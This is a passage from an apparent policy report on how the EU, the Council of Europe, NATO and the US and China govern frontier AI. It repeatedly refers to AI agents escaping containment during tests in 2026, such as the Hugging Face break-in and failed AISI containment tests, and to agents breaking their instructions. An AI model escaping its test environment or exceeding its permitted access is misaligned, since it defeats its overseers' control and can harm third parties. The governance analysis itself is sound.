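The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National regulators do not, so small members such as Malta don't need their own laboratories to examine models such as GPT-6. The obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the Commission, the Office can now request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so the percentage sets the limit for any company with sales above €500 million.

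The Office has used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Sources differ on the exact date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent two groups of letters, which press reports often conflate. It sent questions about transparency and copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. It sent developers of some of the most advanced models questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

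The summer's break-ins led to a further round of questions in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the Office asked both companies about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

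On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same position on 6 December. By then the Commission had announced no finding of a breach or fine under these rules.

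Enforcement has started slowly, partly by design. The Commission calls confidential "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and intends to use its formal powers where these fall short. The dialogues may well have improved developers' practices, but outsiders cannot see which changes a company made because of them, so the dialogues are poor evidence that the law has changed anyone's conduct.

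Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has hired outside specialists to make up some of the shortfall, including METR, a Californian group that tests models for dangerous autonomy (The Irish Times (2026)). It can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, which is separate from the UN's, though Yoshua Bengio sits on both.

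### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act. The law was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Its main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

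Much of the AI Act has been postponed, but the AI Office's powers over frontier models still start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Office among the changes. The Office now also supervises AI systems that run on their maker's own model, such as some chatbots, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Does the Act cover an accident in a test?

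The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts consider the Act inapplicable to the summer's test incidents because of this exemption.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources say the Commission might also treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

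The text offers support for both sides. The duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development, and developers must notify the Commission while they are still training. A regulator could hardly enforce either requirement if its authority began on the day of sale. On the other hand, the exemption has no exception for accidents, and the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, which is a poor description of an escape. Much may depend on whether the models in each test were already on sale in Europe, because the exemption is far harder to invoke for a model on the market.

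If the companies challenge the Commission's reading, the EU's Court of Justice will decide. A defeat would be a serious setback for the EU, because the summer's accidents all happened in the phase that the exemption covers.

### Why a Californian company complies

The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission can close a market of 450 million people to a company, although it cannot send officers into a building in San Francisco. The Act is thus a condition of market access, the largest now in force for frontier models.

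The earlier example of a race between two developers shows roughly how large these penalties are. A developer that skipped safety checks against a careful rival had sales of 2.4 units a round, 1.4 of which it gained by skipping them. A fine of 3 per cent of sales would be 0.07 units, about a twentieth of that gain. The EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output, and if it also buys a sixth of the AI, losing the European market would cost the developer 0.4 units, which is still less than it gained. The example is extreme because it sets the cost of safety at a quarter of the entire market, and real checks presumably cost much less. But it suggests that the power to order a withdrawal matters more than the fine, and that a bloc of the EU's size gains from having other countries act with it.

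Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing positions on whether EU rules also protect people in Kenya or Barbados. One is that the rules need not spread, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the EU's paperwork only for Europe. Data protection was different, because companies rebuilt their systems to meet the EU's standard and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. The other position is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and no developer wants to maintain a separate model for each continent. The second argument seems better for frontier safety, since a developer that has trained a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen has little to gain by undoing that for Kenya. However, Kenyan regulators do not gain the right to read a developer's reports to the AI Office.

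This pressure works only on developers that need the European market. A company can launch late in Europe or not at all; in 2024 Meta held back some Llama models, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. It can also keep its strongest model for its own use. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided that no product or service for others depends on them and nobody's rights are affected. A model that writes its developer's next model could meet that description, and the risk that worries Amodei most arises in this kind of work.

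Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, goes further and considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal probes to raise the tension. The AI Office was cautious in its first months, which fits Leicht's account but could equally be because it is a new regulator with a small staff. A decision on the two probes will be better evidence of whether he is right.

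### Five months of asking for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The company gave a preview to a small group of mainly American organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. It did not sell the model openly. European banks, hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and the Commission wanted a European body to have the model too.

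By May the EU had tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber AI model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI was offering the AI Office its own cyber model. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure of access "if needed" once the enforcement powers began in August, in remarks quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

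Officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco, and one person familiar with the plans expected any decision to need US government approval (Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*). In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. Washington then restricted foreign access to the model, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

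ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, after the White House had eased its restrictions. Selected partners had first received that version three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. A source in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) said the UK's AI Security Institute did not get it either, although the institute had been among the first outside the United States to test the original.

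The Office's powers may not have secured access, though it came about five weeks after they began. The Commission spoke of "constructive engagement", the timing fits the easing of US restrictions about as well, and Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the powers began. The Act was also poorly suited to obtaining access in this case. The Office can seek access to a model to check that its provider obeys rules for the European market, but Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale there, so a threat to exclude it would have been weak. ENISA wanted the model for defence, more as a customer than as a regulator.

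European leaders seem to have concluded that relying on foreign AI puts their supply at risk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned about this reliance on 30 November, saying "Others will decide what we get" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). IAPP reported that Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, described the EU's summer action plan on cybersecurity and AI as a blueprint for organising access to models. If 27 countries with a shared regulator waited months for access, Estonia or Cyprus could expect little from asking alone.

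### How small members count in the Council

Fifteen of the EU's 27 members are small states. They help make the AI Act through the Council of the EU (a different body from the Council of Europe), where ministers from the national governments vote. A law of this kind needs a majority in the directly elected European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU had about 450 million people in January 2025, according to Eurostat, so the states in favour must represent roughly 293 million.

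| States voting in favour | Number | People (millions) | Share of EU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 small members | 15 | 62 | 14% | Fails on population |
| The 15 with Germany, France and Italy | 18 | 273 | 61% | Fails on population |
| The 15 with Germany, France, Italy and Spain | 19 | 322 | 72% | Passes |
| The 12 larger members | 12 | 388 | 86% | Fails on number of states |
| The 12 with Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta | 15 | 390 | 87% | Passes |

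The small members can meet the required number of states but have less than a quarter of the required population. The large members have more than enough people but need three more states, and the three smallest, with 2.3 million inhabitants between them, would be enough. Small states therefore have little chance of passing a law that the large ones oppose, but a fair chance of winning concessions in return for their support.

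Blocking a proposal is easier than passing one. States with more than 35% of the population, about 158 million people, can block it if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy have 47% but still need a fourth state, which could be as small as Malta. Any thirteen states can also block, because only fourteen are then left to vote in favour. The thirteen smallest members have 43 million people, under 10% of the total. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Estonia has a veto in NATO but not in these votes, and no other government, large or small, can block a rule on frontier models alone. Ministers know these thresholds when they negotiate, and they usually continue until nearly everyone agrees.

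The presidency of the Council rotates every six months, so each member holds it once every thirteen and a half years. The presidency chairs the ministers' meetings on legislation and negotiates with the Parliament on their behalf. Cyprus, with just under a million people, held it from January to June 2026, and Ireland, with 5.4 million, from July to December. Cyprus handled almost all of the Council's work on the AI omnibus. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May and the Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, one day before the Cypriot term ended. The delay had to become law before the old deadline for high-risk systems, 2 August. A presidency controls the timetable and the compromise drafts, but Cyprus did not choose the direction of the law, because the Commission had proposed the delay before the Cypriot term began.

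Ireland had no comparable law to finish. In November it hosted an informal meeting in Dublin where EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Mistral as guests. The leaders agreed to return to the subject in early 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). Ireland had little influence as host, because the president of the European Council, António Costa, chairs the leaders' meetings.

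Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, so Luxembourg has the same representation as Germany. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities in applying the AI Act. The Commission must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot order or forbid an evaluation.

Small states can also contribute expertise. The scientific panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity, with at most three from any country. The European Commission's list includes at least one national of each of the fifteen small members, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and an alert can lead to a model evaluation. It has already contributed questions to the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Membership probably gives a specialist from Tallinn or Valletta as much access to a frontier developer's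 answers as anyone has outside the companies and the larger institutes.

A small government can also contribute ideas. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary, with 9.5 million people, has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which resembles Amodei's plan for outside evaluators with employee-like access. Hungary's proposal would let the EU see internal models, where the Act's authority is most doubtful. It remains a proposal, however, and companies outside the EU would have to agree to it.

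### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected. They must also have a framework for identifying and reducing risks, and consider whether a moratorium or ban on certain uses is needed. A conference of the parties would review how each country meets these obligations.

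The convention's duties are firmest for public authorities and for companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply these duties or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose, and it must declare which it has chosen. One state could therefore regulate its frontier developers by statute while another encouraged a voluntary code, and both could claim to comply.

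States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A government that uses a frontier model to find flaws in a rival's networks can therefore exclude that work from the treaty. The AI Act similarly exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

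The convention also excludes research and development until a system becomes available for use, but unlike the AI Act, it makes an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escapes from a test and enters a database of personal information might well meet that condition, so on paper the convention covers such an accident more clearly than the AI Act does. However, it would apply only through whatever law each party had passed.

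The convention is not in force. Five parties must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the EU had done so, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose, which is a loose constraint. Portfolio uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for this situation, in which governments improve their reputations by signing a binding treaty that is not yet in force. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, who has made American dominance in AI a theme of his policy.

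Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino, all small states, signed the convention on the day it opened. Small states could also bring it into force, which requires five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. EU countries left signing to the Union when the treaty opened, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which are small. If Iceland, Norway, Moldova and San Marino ratified alongside the EU, the convention would take effect after about three months, even if the UK and the US did not ratify.

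Their effect would be mainly institutional, as the conference of the parties would start work and could, over time, develop shared expectations of what the vague duties mean. Countries outside Europe can join, but participation has been uneven. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations were Latin American and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. China did not take part.

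The convention would have very little effect on frontier developers, because it sets no computing threshold, no required test before release, no deadline for reporting an incident and no fine. Its conference is not a court and cannot impose penalties. The convention mainly addresses decisions about individuals, such as a welfare office's use of a faulty algorithm, and may prove useful there. A state that wanted to control a model able to attack a power grid could cite the convention's duty to reduce risks, but it would still have to write the law, find the testers and gain access to the model by itself.

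## NATO: a military alliance and frontier models

The UN's panel and Dialogue, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention all leave out military AI, and NATO's interest in AI begins with military uses. NATO's members are bound by a 1949 treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. It now has 32 members, including the United States but not China. Sixteen are small states, from Iceland to Hungary.

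NATO's members meet in the North Atlantic Council and decide by consensus, without a vote. Officials often circulate a draft that counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. Admitting a new member requires every ally's consent, and Hungary ratified Sweden's entry only in February 2024, 21 months after Sweden applied. A small ally can therefore block a decision or bargain over it, but NATO cannot pass laws that bind companies, even if all 32 governments agree.

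### Six principles and a review board

In its first AI strategy, of October 2021, NATO set out six Principles of Responsible Use:

- Lawfulness: allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- Responsibility and accountability: a human being remains clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand an application and review its methods and sources.
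- Reliability: each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and allies test it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: allies take active steps to reduce unintended bias.

NATO's AI principles cover applications that NATO and its members "develop and consider for deployment". A model that OpenAI trains for the general market falls outside them until an army or a NATO agency considers using it. The governability principle comes closest to addressing loss of control. The reliability principle is hard to apply to frontier models, because a general-purpose model has no well-defined use. An army that has tested a model as a translator knows little about how it will behave as an agent with network access. The principles are soft law, and the allies stated that they do not change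 existing obligations.

NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practice. Each country nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, business or civil society, so Montenegro has as many seats as the United States. NATO asked the board to write toolkits and a certification standard. The standard covers how a team builds and manages a system but does not limit how capable the system may be. Project leaders in NATO's own agencies assess themselves against the principles, and the agencies must meet the standard once the board has issued it. National armed forces may choose whether to use it. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to quick adoption. That is reasonable for an office that helps armies use software, but a body meant to restrain developers would sometimes have to hold a system back while the evidence was unclear.

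Allies revised NATO's AI strategy in July 2024, after generative AI had spread. In the new text, NATO mentions "frontier or foundation AI models" and calls the safety concerns about new AI technologies significant, particularly for military use. The measures are mostly about adoption. Allies want more uses of AI, commitments to AI in their defence planning, and a shared testing system built on centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence technology. Those centres are to check whether armed forces can use an application safely, but they have no say in whether a company may train or release a model. NATO also promises to use its "convening power" to influence international norms and acknowledges that it needs to understand public and private AI safety bodies better. The strategy doesn't set a capability threshold or require anyone to report incidents.

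### Ankara, 7 and 8 July 2026

Several allies came to the Ankara summit unhappy about their access to frontier models. Germany and others had been asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos since April. The US government had put export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable, in June and lifted them a week before the summit, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber policy, argued that every capability open to adversaries is also open to allies if they move first (Stanciuc, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026). Her argument holds only for allies that can get the models, which in July depended on the US government.

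The agenda had an item on "emerging and disruptive technologies". Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă*, which retells a Politico report, quotes Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, to explain why the real discussion would happen informally. She says governments do not formally discuss a subject that is not yet ripe for consensus. The consensus rule can thus keep a subject out of formal discussion without anyone using a veto. A White House official said that the administration was working with allies on collective security "without compromising" innovation, Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* reported. The State Department wanted each ally to invest in cyber tools and adopt trusted AI, according to *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*, an article on the Slovenian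 news site 24ur.

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* contains only four words on AI, stating that allies are "adopting powerful AI models" in a sentence that also announces a "warfighting cloud", a shared computing system for military data. It does not mention reliable access for allies, tests before a model reaches a military network, or what one government should tell the others when a model escapes. Summit declarations are short, and allies may have gone further in private. Still, the UN's Global Dialogue was in session in Geneva on the day the summit opened, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in thirteen days after the summit closed. The declaration reflects neither the UN panel's warning, published a week earlier, nor the general worry about control.

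The most direct call for governance came at the summit's industry forum rather than the leaders' meeting. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, said there that the next step should be a global body to govern AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Лидеры Финляндии и Нидерландов призвали создать центр управления ИИ* (2026). He did not suggest that NATO should be that body. He also warned Europeans not to imagine that they could do without American technology.

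The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* identifies a different risk in the declaration. Allied systems need common standards to exchange data, and whoever defines those standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. If the standards are based on American software, Europe's armies would become able to work together but less free to change supplier.

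### NATO as a customer of OpenAI

In December 2025 NATO was building a chatbot on an OpenAI model to help commanders during cyber incidents, but had not yet used it, even in exercises (tportal's *NATO simulirao kako bi izgledao digitalni kolaps Europe*). On 17 November 2026, during a NATO technology conference in Izmir, OpenAI announced that it was supplying the alliance with tools from Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders (The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*). The customer is the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks and uses the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and find and repair flaws.

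According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, or about 115,000 a second, counting both what its staff feed in and what the models produce. Libero's *La Nato arruola l'intelligenza artificiale di OpenAI contro gli hacker* points out that this figure measures the amount of work, not its quality, and that it is still unclear which networks are covered, how data is handled and what the price is.

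OpenAI's better evidence comes from customers other than NATO. The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the EU institutions' emergency response team used several frontier models to examine 27 software projects. The models flagged 220 possible problems. By November, the projects' maintainers had assessed 88 and confirmed 84. Poland's response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, which the manufacturer fixed. NATO could reasonably expect similar results, but OpenAI has not said how many flaws have been found or repaired on the alliance's networks.

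The case for buying the tools is that AI could make attacks faster. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, said that years could once pass between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that used it, and that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes. NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence has grown tenfold, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The alliance also works with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak firm ESET, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*.

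### Whether a buyer can restrain a developer

As a customer, NATO can set conditions by contract that a regulator could impose only through law. It could require notice of any containment breach within two days, the results of safety tests, or the right to run its own tests before an update reaches its networks. It could also turn the principle of governability into a clause that lets it stop paying. Dylan Browne, who heads the communications agency, said that NATO would use what it learns about costs and usage to "evaluate competing solutions" (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*). Being able to switch suppliers would give NATO some bargaining power. OpenAI says that it is fully committed to NATO's principles for adopting AI responsibly, but neither side has published a contract term that puts those principles into effect.

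In the race between two developers described earlier, a buyer with 1% of the market could take away only a small fraction of what an offender gained, and NATO's agencies are unlikely to be a much larger customer than that. The defence ministries of NATO's 32 member countries would together be a much larger customer, but a clause common to all of them would need American consent. A smaller group of ministries would have to agree on a clause outside NATO's formal procedures.

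A deeper difficulty is that NATO buys a model for its skill at finding ways into software, which is also what makes the model dangerous in other hands. If NATO believes Russia and China are acquiring the same ability, it will be reluctant to ask its own suppliers to slow down. It also comes to depend on those suppliers. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* reports that Ukraine's army relies on SpaceX satellites for battlefield communications, and that limits on access to the military version have raised concern about how much influence a private company has over operations. Once the people who guard NATO's networks use a model every day, NATO could not carry out a threat to cancel the contract without weakening its own defences.

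Procurement could therefore give NATO better information about the models it uses and faster warning when one misbehaves. This would be useful, because OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in came weeks after the company's first internal alarm. But procurement would have little effect on how fast a company trains its next model.

### Washington and the European allies

Even the modest consensus of 2021 is under strain. In a November brief on AI in a more European NATO, the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn (ICDS, 2026) argues that the common principles depended on American leadership. Europeans assumed that the United States would follow them, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would comply.

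According to the brief, the second Trump administration has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy because of competition with China. A presidential memorandum calls for the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and to protect models from Chinese influence, and the Pentagon's AI strategy has similar aims. European governments ask how to adopt AI safely, transparently and accountably, and do not treat speed as an end in itself. The brief partly accepts the American reasoning, since slow adoption also leads to deaths if an enemy adopts faster, and it too calls for Europe to deploy military AI more quickly. It recommends that European allies become able to use advanced models in defence without the United States, and that they build an entire European AI industry for this purpose.

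The nearest European candidate is the partnership between the German defence company Helsing and the French developer Mistral, which plan to build AI models into defence platforms (IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*). Mistral's models fall short of the frontier, according to the published estimates that Schwab and colleagues use. If Europe did catch up, another developer would join the race and allies would have less reason to accept American terms, but neither change would slow any developer down.

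The disagreement also matters in practice on the battlefield. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, observes that allies have made their machines compatible without agreeing who may authorise them to act. Suppose two countries run the same weapons system, it proposes a strike faster than a person can review it, and one country's rules permit the strike while the other's forbid it. NATO has not settled whose rule applies or who is accountable. Oktenli proposes that, before the allies field such a system, each country declare its threshold in a form the system can read. NATO could solve this kind of problem by itself, whatever the outcome of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

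The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* says a grand agreement on AI between the United States and Europe is not feasible for now, because US policy is unpredictable, Europe is divided on China, and the US administration treats allies as export destinations. Much of what NATO could do on frontier risk would require an agreement of this kind.

### The Tallinn Manual

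NATO's best-known contribution to rules for a new technology came from a centre that Estonia hosts, and the alliance itself never adopted that work. In spring 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of the country's banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic for about three weeks. Estonia had already proposed a cyber defence centre to NATO, and the attacks won support for the proposal. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence opened in Tallinn in 2008. Its member countries fund it, and it is outside NATO's chain of command, so it can start a project without the consent of all the allies.

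In 2009 the centre invited Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, to lead about twenty experts in examining how existing law on war and the use of force applies to cyber operations. Governments broadly expected that it did apply, but few had said how. The experts worked in a personal capacity. They included a rule only if all of them accepted it, and recorded their disagreements in a commentary underneath. Cambridge University Press published the *Tallinn Manual*, with 95 rules, in 2013.

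Critics objected that the authors came from a few Western countries, and Russian officials accused them of legitimising cyberwar. For the second edition, the centre brought in experts from more countries, including one from China, and extended the subject to peacetime operations. The Netherlands, a middle power, invited more than 50 states to The Hague to comment on drafts. The second edition, published in 2017, had 154 rules.

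No state has to follow the manual's rules, but it became a standard reference for government lawyers, who need an answer quickly when an attack occurs and could find a numbered rule with the arguments on each side. Germany cited it repeatedly in its official position of 2021. Other governments defined their views by disagreeing with it. The United Kingdom rejected the manual's claim that a cyber operation can break international law merely by violating another state's sovereignty. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that countries may take countermeasures of their own to help a victim, which most of the manual's experts had denied.

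The Tallinn Manual changed how governments argue about cyber operations, but there is little evidence that it changed how they conduct them. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the manual's first edition and found it unclear whether states were ready to accept its rules. Victims often preferred to stay silent or to accuse an attacker without naming the law it had broken.

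The same method would suit some questions about frontier AI. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and disables a hospital network in Tartu. Under the second edition, a state must take feasible measures to stop its territory from being used for cyber operations that seriously harm another state's rights. Most of the experts thought this duty begins when the state knows, or should know, of the operation, and does not include a general duty of prevention. On that reading, the US government would have to act once it learned of the escape, but would not have had to inspect the laboratory beforehand. The United Kingdom, among others, doubts that the duty is binding law. A group of lawyers and engineers could work through a dozen such cases, and governments that disagreed would at least have to explain their reasons.

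The method fails where there is no law to interpret. No treaty or custom sets a capability threshold or requires a test before release, so experts who wrote such rules would be making proposals that others could ignore. The cyber manual was also written for states, whose lawyers wanted guidance, while rules on testing would have to apply to companies. Independent experts also drafted the EU's Code of Practice, but developers take it seriously because it is backed by a regulator that can fine them. Each edition of the manual took about four years, which is too slow for any rule that refers to what models can do.

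For a small state the precedent is still encouraging. Estonia contributed a well-understood problem, a building and a share of the staff and money, without needing a large research budget or anyone's vote in the North Atlantic Council. It gave up control of the content, which made the result more credible. A host outside NATO would find it easier to recruit Chinese experts for a manual on AI.

### What NATO could do in an emergency

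Cyber Coalition, NATO's main cyber defence exercise, showed the alliance's practical strengths. Twenty-nine allies and five partner countries took part from 27 November to 4 December 2026, directed from a cyber range owned by Estonia's defence ministry. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reported about 1,800 participants, most of them connecting remotely from their own countries. Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* gives 1,300, close to its figure for 2025. For the first time, teams defended digital copies of their own countries. In the scenario described in UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance’s history in Estonia*, an unnamed enemy attacked power grids, aviation and railways across Eastern Europe and the Balkans.

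Ireland, a small state outside the alliance, had more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks for the cyber defence exercise, including 18 from its main electricity company and a team from the health service, whose systems criminals crippled in 2021. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of the virtual power grid for ten or fifteen minutes. NATO's cyber security centre supplied a platform for sharing threat intelligence, and each national team had lawyers. Few other organisations rehearse cyber defence with so many governments at once, and the defenders' work would be much the same if the intruder were a runaway AI agent.

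Yet Cyber Coalition does not use AI, as its lead planner Alan Sewell confirmed to reporters (HeadTopics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats*). The Tallinn centre has moved faster, and participants in its Crossed Swords exercise this year used OpenAI's tools to build AI agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them. Adding a scenario about an escaped model to next year's Cyber Coalition would need no treaty, and would show whether a ministry in Riga knows whom to contact at OpenAI.

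The ranges could also serve as testing sites. Containment failed in AISI's July tests, and militaries have long experience of keeping dangerous software away from real networks. The Estonian range would need changes first, because its exercises rely on connections to dozens of countries. Developers would also have to hand over their models, which they have so far done more readily for civilian institutes.

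Collective defence is poorly suited to accidents. Ellermann-Kingombe said that a large cyberattack could, in some circumstances, justify invoking Article 5, the treaty's promise of mutual defence. But Article 5 presupposes an attacker. If an American company's model caused harm by accident, there would be no enemy to deter, and the country most answerable for the harm would be an ally. NATO's research has also concentrated on enemies. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability. That conclusion is defensible when an enemy tampers with data or models, but it is harder to reconcile with the UN panel's finding that some agents already break their instructions without any enemy's help.

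NATO can prepare its members for an accident with a Chinese model, but it is a poor place to agree with China on preventing one. China is not a member, and NATO officials list it with Russia, North Korea and Iran as a main source of cyber threats, so Beijing would see any NATO proposal to restrain frontier AI as an attempt to restrain China.

Under Article 4 of the treaty, any member that considers its security threatened, however small it is, can call the others to consultations without needing consensus. Estonia did so in September 2025, after Russian fighter jets entered its airspace, and the Council met four days later. It could do the same after a serious AI incident, such as a model's escape. The consultations would use secure channels and include American officials, who, along with the company whose model had escaped, would hold most of the facts.

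## The United States and China as makers of the rules

One argument for leaving the rules to the United States and China is that, after a serious incident with a frontier model, the people who know most about it and the officials who can order the developer to act will probably be in one of those two countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China about 15%, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. An agreement between the two would cover nearly all frontier developers, which no agreement without them could do. Two governments can also settle a text faster than the UN's 193 member states, and each can enforce it under its own laws. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 through talks between the two countries alone.

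In the race between two developers, suppose one is American and the other Chinese, and both skip safety checks, so that each earns 2 units a round. If only the US government makes its developer keep the checks, that developer's earnings fall to 0.6 and its Chinese rival's rise to 2.4. If both governments require the checks, each developer earns 1 and neither gains ground on the other. A joint rule therefore overcomes the main objection to a national one, provided each government can tell whether the other is enforcing it.

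For Kenya or Estonia, the arrangement is worth having only if the United States and China restrain their developers and consider the safety of foreigners when they do so.

### American policy: no global rules, and voluntary ones at home

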